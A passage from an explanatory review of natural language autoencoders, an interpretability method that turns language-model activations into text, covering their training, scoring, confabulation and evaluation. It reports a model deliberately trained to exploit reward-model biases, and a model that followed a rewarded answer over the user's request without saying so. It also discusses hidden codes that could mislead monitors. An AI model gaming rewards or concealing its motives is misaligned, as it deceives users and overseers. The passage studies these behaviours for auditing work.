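The order in which people read an entry may also matter. One expert read a summary of the labels before the passages. For one feature, the expert read "missing" in the summary, found few passages that matched that idea and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the labels were right. The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way, but the two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem. Three people are too few to establish the effect, but Kim and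 colleagues recommend that interfaces make users look at the evidence before they see the labels.

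## Natural language autoencoders: written explanations without fixed entries

A natural language autoencoder takes one activation vector from a language model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Most of the interfaces described so far instead have a fixed list of entries, and the viewer looks up the ones that an input activates.

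The first objection to dictionaries is that their vocabulary is fixed. A sparse autoencoder can't express anything its features don't cover, and the gaps are hard to predict. The second objection is that each feature must be interpreted before anyone can read it.

The team found such a gap when they had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the odd behaviours. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder, also trained on general text, often mentioned that idea directly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language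 Autoencoders* (2026), agents that used this autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in the place where the model would normally receive a word, and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces an activation vector. Training minimises the average of

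‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write ones like those with the smallest error.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. Gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor could turn it back into the right vector. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

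The team prevented this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The team trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from this style. The explanations are in English because they began as imitations of Claude's guesses, and the reconstruction error does little to keep them in English.

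### Fraction of variance explained

The usual score for a natural language autoencoder is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the test uses two word pieces, one from a recipe and one from a court report. The average of their activation vectors is (0.8, 0).

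| Word piece from | Original | Rebuilt from text | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| Court report | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.080 | 0.36 |

The average error is 0.104, so the FVE is 1 − 0.104/0.36, or about 0.71. In the real experiments, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

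*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argued in 2018 that putting a network's abstractions into words loses information, but it had no way to measure the loss. The FVE measures some of it. With the best explanations so far, 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations isn't recovered from the English text. Language isn't the only cause, since the explanations are only a few hundred word pieces long and better training might recover more.

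The score can also exaggerate how much a person learns from the text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. If the verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back, the FVE would stay the same, but readers would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

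A high FVE can also come from a small part of the explanation. In most explanations, the last paragraph describes the final word piece. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only this paragraph in the warm start. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the full version. Much of the score may therefore reflect what the model has just read, which a person could see from the text.

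### Editing a rhyme before the model writes it

An explanation can mention something that isn't in the text yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The team took the activation vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and its explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times.

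This could have been a guess by the verbaliser, which is a capable language model and might expect a rabbit in a poem about a carrot. To check whether the model was using this information, the team edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one rebuilt vector from the other gave a direction from rabbit to mouse, which they added to the model's activations at the line break:

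h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ_mouse − ĥ_rabbit) / ‖ĥ_mouse − ĥ_rabbit‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the explanation can be turned into a direction that affects the rhyme. It's weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan.

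A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and added the resulting direction to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer.

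Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the added direction might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then affect the choice, but it might not be a belief. The objection is fair, but it applies to most steering experiments, including those with features from sparse autoencoders.

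### Invented details

The explanation that correctly mentioned a rabbit also included a quote about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Explanations often contain such inventions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge split the explanations from four publicly released autoencoders into separate claims and compared each claim with the source text. The text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the autoencoder. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name, and the explanation gave several other names, all wrong.

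These figures may understate how often claims about the model's plans are correct, since the text wouldn't support a correct claim about a future rhyme either. The explanations also contained a lot of useful information. A second AI judge, given only the explanation and ten candidate continuations of the text, picked the real one at least 96% of the time.

An explanation's general subject is more reliable than its details. For Claude Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures of 64% for plausible claims about themes, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring word pieces. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true, but they could test this only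 on claims about the text, which readers can check anyway. Nobody knows how well the rule works for claims about the model's reasoning, where readers need it most.

Šekrst and Geld explain the inventions by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing what it does. Suppose an explanation mentions the word "unfortunately" and adds that the model is trying to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of the word alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

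Two experiments support this account. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims in one autoencoder's explanations with false ones and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, only about 2% made a detectable difference when replaced. The true share is probably higher, since the test wasn't very sensitive, but the reconstruction score clearly depended more on the gist than on individual facts. The couplet edit may have worked partly because it changed every mention of the rabbit at once.

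*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test, in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one. An AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Both figures come from a small, fairly old model with limited training data, and Claude's autoencoders do much better. But the comparison shows that an autoencoder can have a high FVE even when its explanations are almost entirely false.

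Rewarding accuracy directly can help, depending on when in training the reward is applied. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used an AI judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy named no university. Applying the reward only in a short final phase of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and caused much less vagueness.

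### No entry to return to

A feature on Neuronpedia keeps the same entry for every input, so readers can compare inputs and correct a bad label once for everyone. A written explanation describes a single activation vector, and because the verbaliser's output is partly random, running it again on the same vector gives different text. Readers therefore have no fixed entry to correct and no number that shows whether two passages activated the same thing.

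To compare inputs, researchers have to search the explanations for particular words or have a language model grade them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the explanations mentioned each language to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The language of the answer appeared in the explanations well before the model started writing in it. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They could discover this without choosing a concept in advance. But word counts also depend on how the verbaliser phrases its explanations, so they aren't a direct substitute for a feature's activation.

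The computation required also limits such comparisons. The verbaliser writes about 500 word pieces to explain each activation vector, and the team considers it impractical to cover whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 word pieces. A sparse autoencoder needs only a simple calculation for each vector.

### Tests with AI readers

None of these studies measured whether the explanations help people understand a model. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, AI agents investigated the model that had a hidden motive, and another AI model graded their reports. People judged 186 explanations and 22 reports, but only to check that the automatic graders were reliable. Denamganaï says that testing human readers at the necessary scale isn't possible and uses AI models instead.

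In Denamganaï's test, an AI reader had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set that also contained eight false ones, each with one or two details changed. The score measures how much an explanation helped the reader. A score of 0% means it helped no more than an explanation of an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The explanations scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when the reader saw the conversation itself. The explanations were much more useful for telling which of several conversations an account described.

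A person can learn facts about a conversation by reading it, so a fairer test would ask about something the text doesn't make obvious. Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, a writer's native language, or the period when a book was written. It was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, so its activations contained some information that it couldn't report when asked. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the explanations would add less for a more capable reader.

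In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help predict behaviour. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. In one case, a model misread code because of its variable names, and renaming them almost eliminated the mistake. Natural language autoencoders didn't improve the agent's predictions, and neither did features from sparse autoencoders. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

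People might read the explanations differently from these agents, which would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could adapt the two-image choice by showing people an explanation and two passages and asking which passage the explanation came from. A harder version would use passages that differ only in a name or a number. If people resemble Denamganaï's AI readers, they will do well on the first version and much worse on the second.
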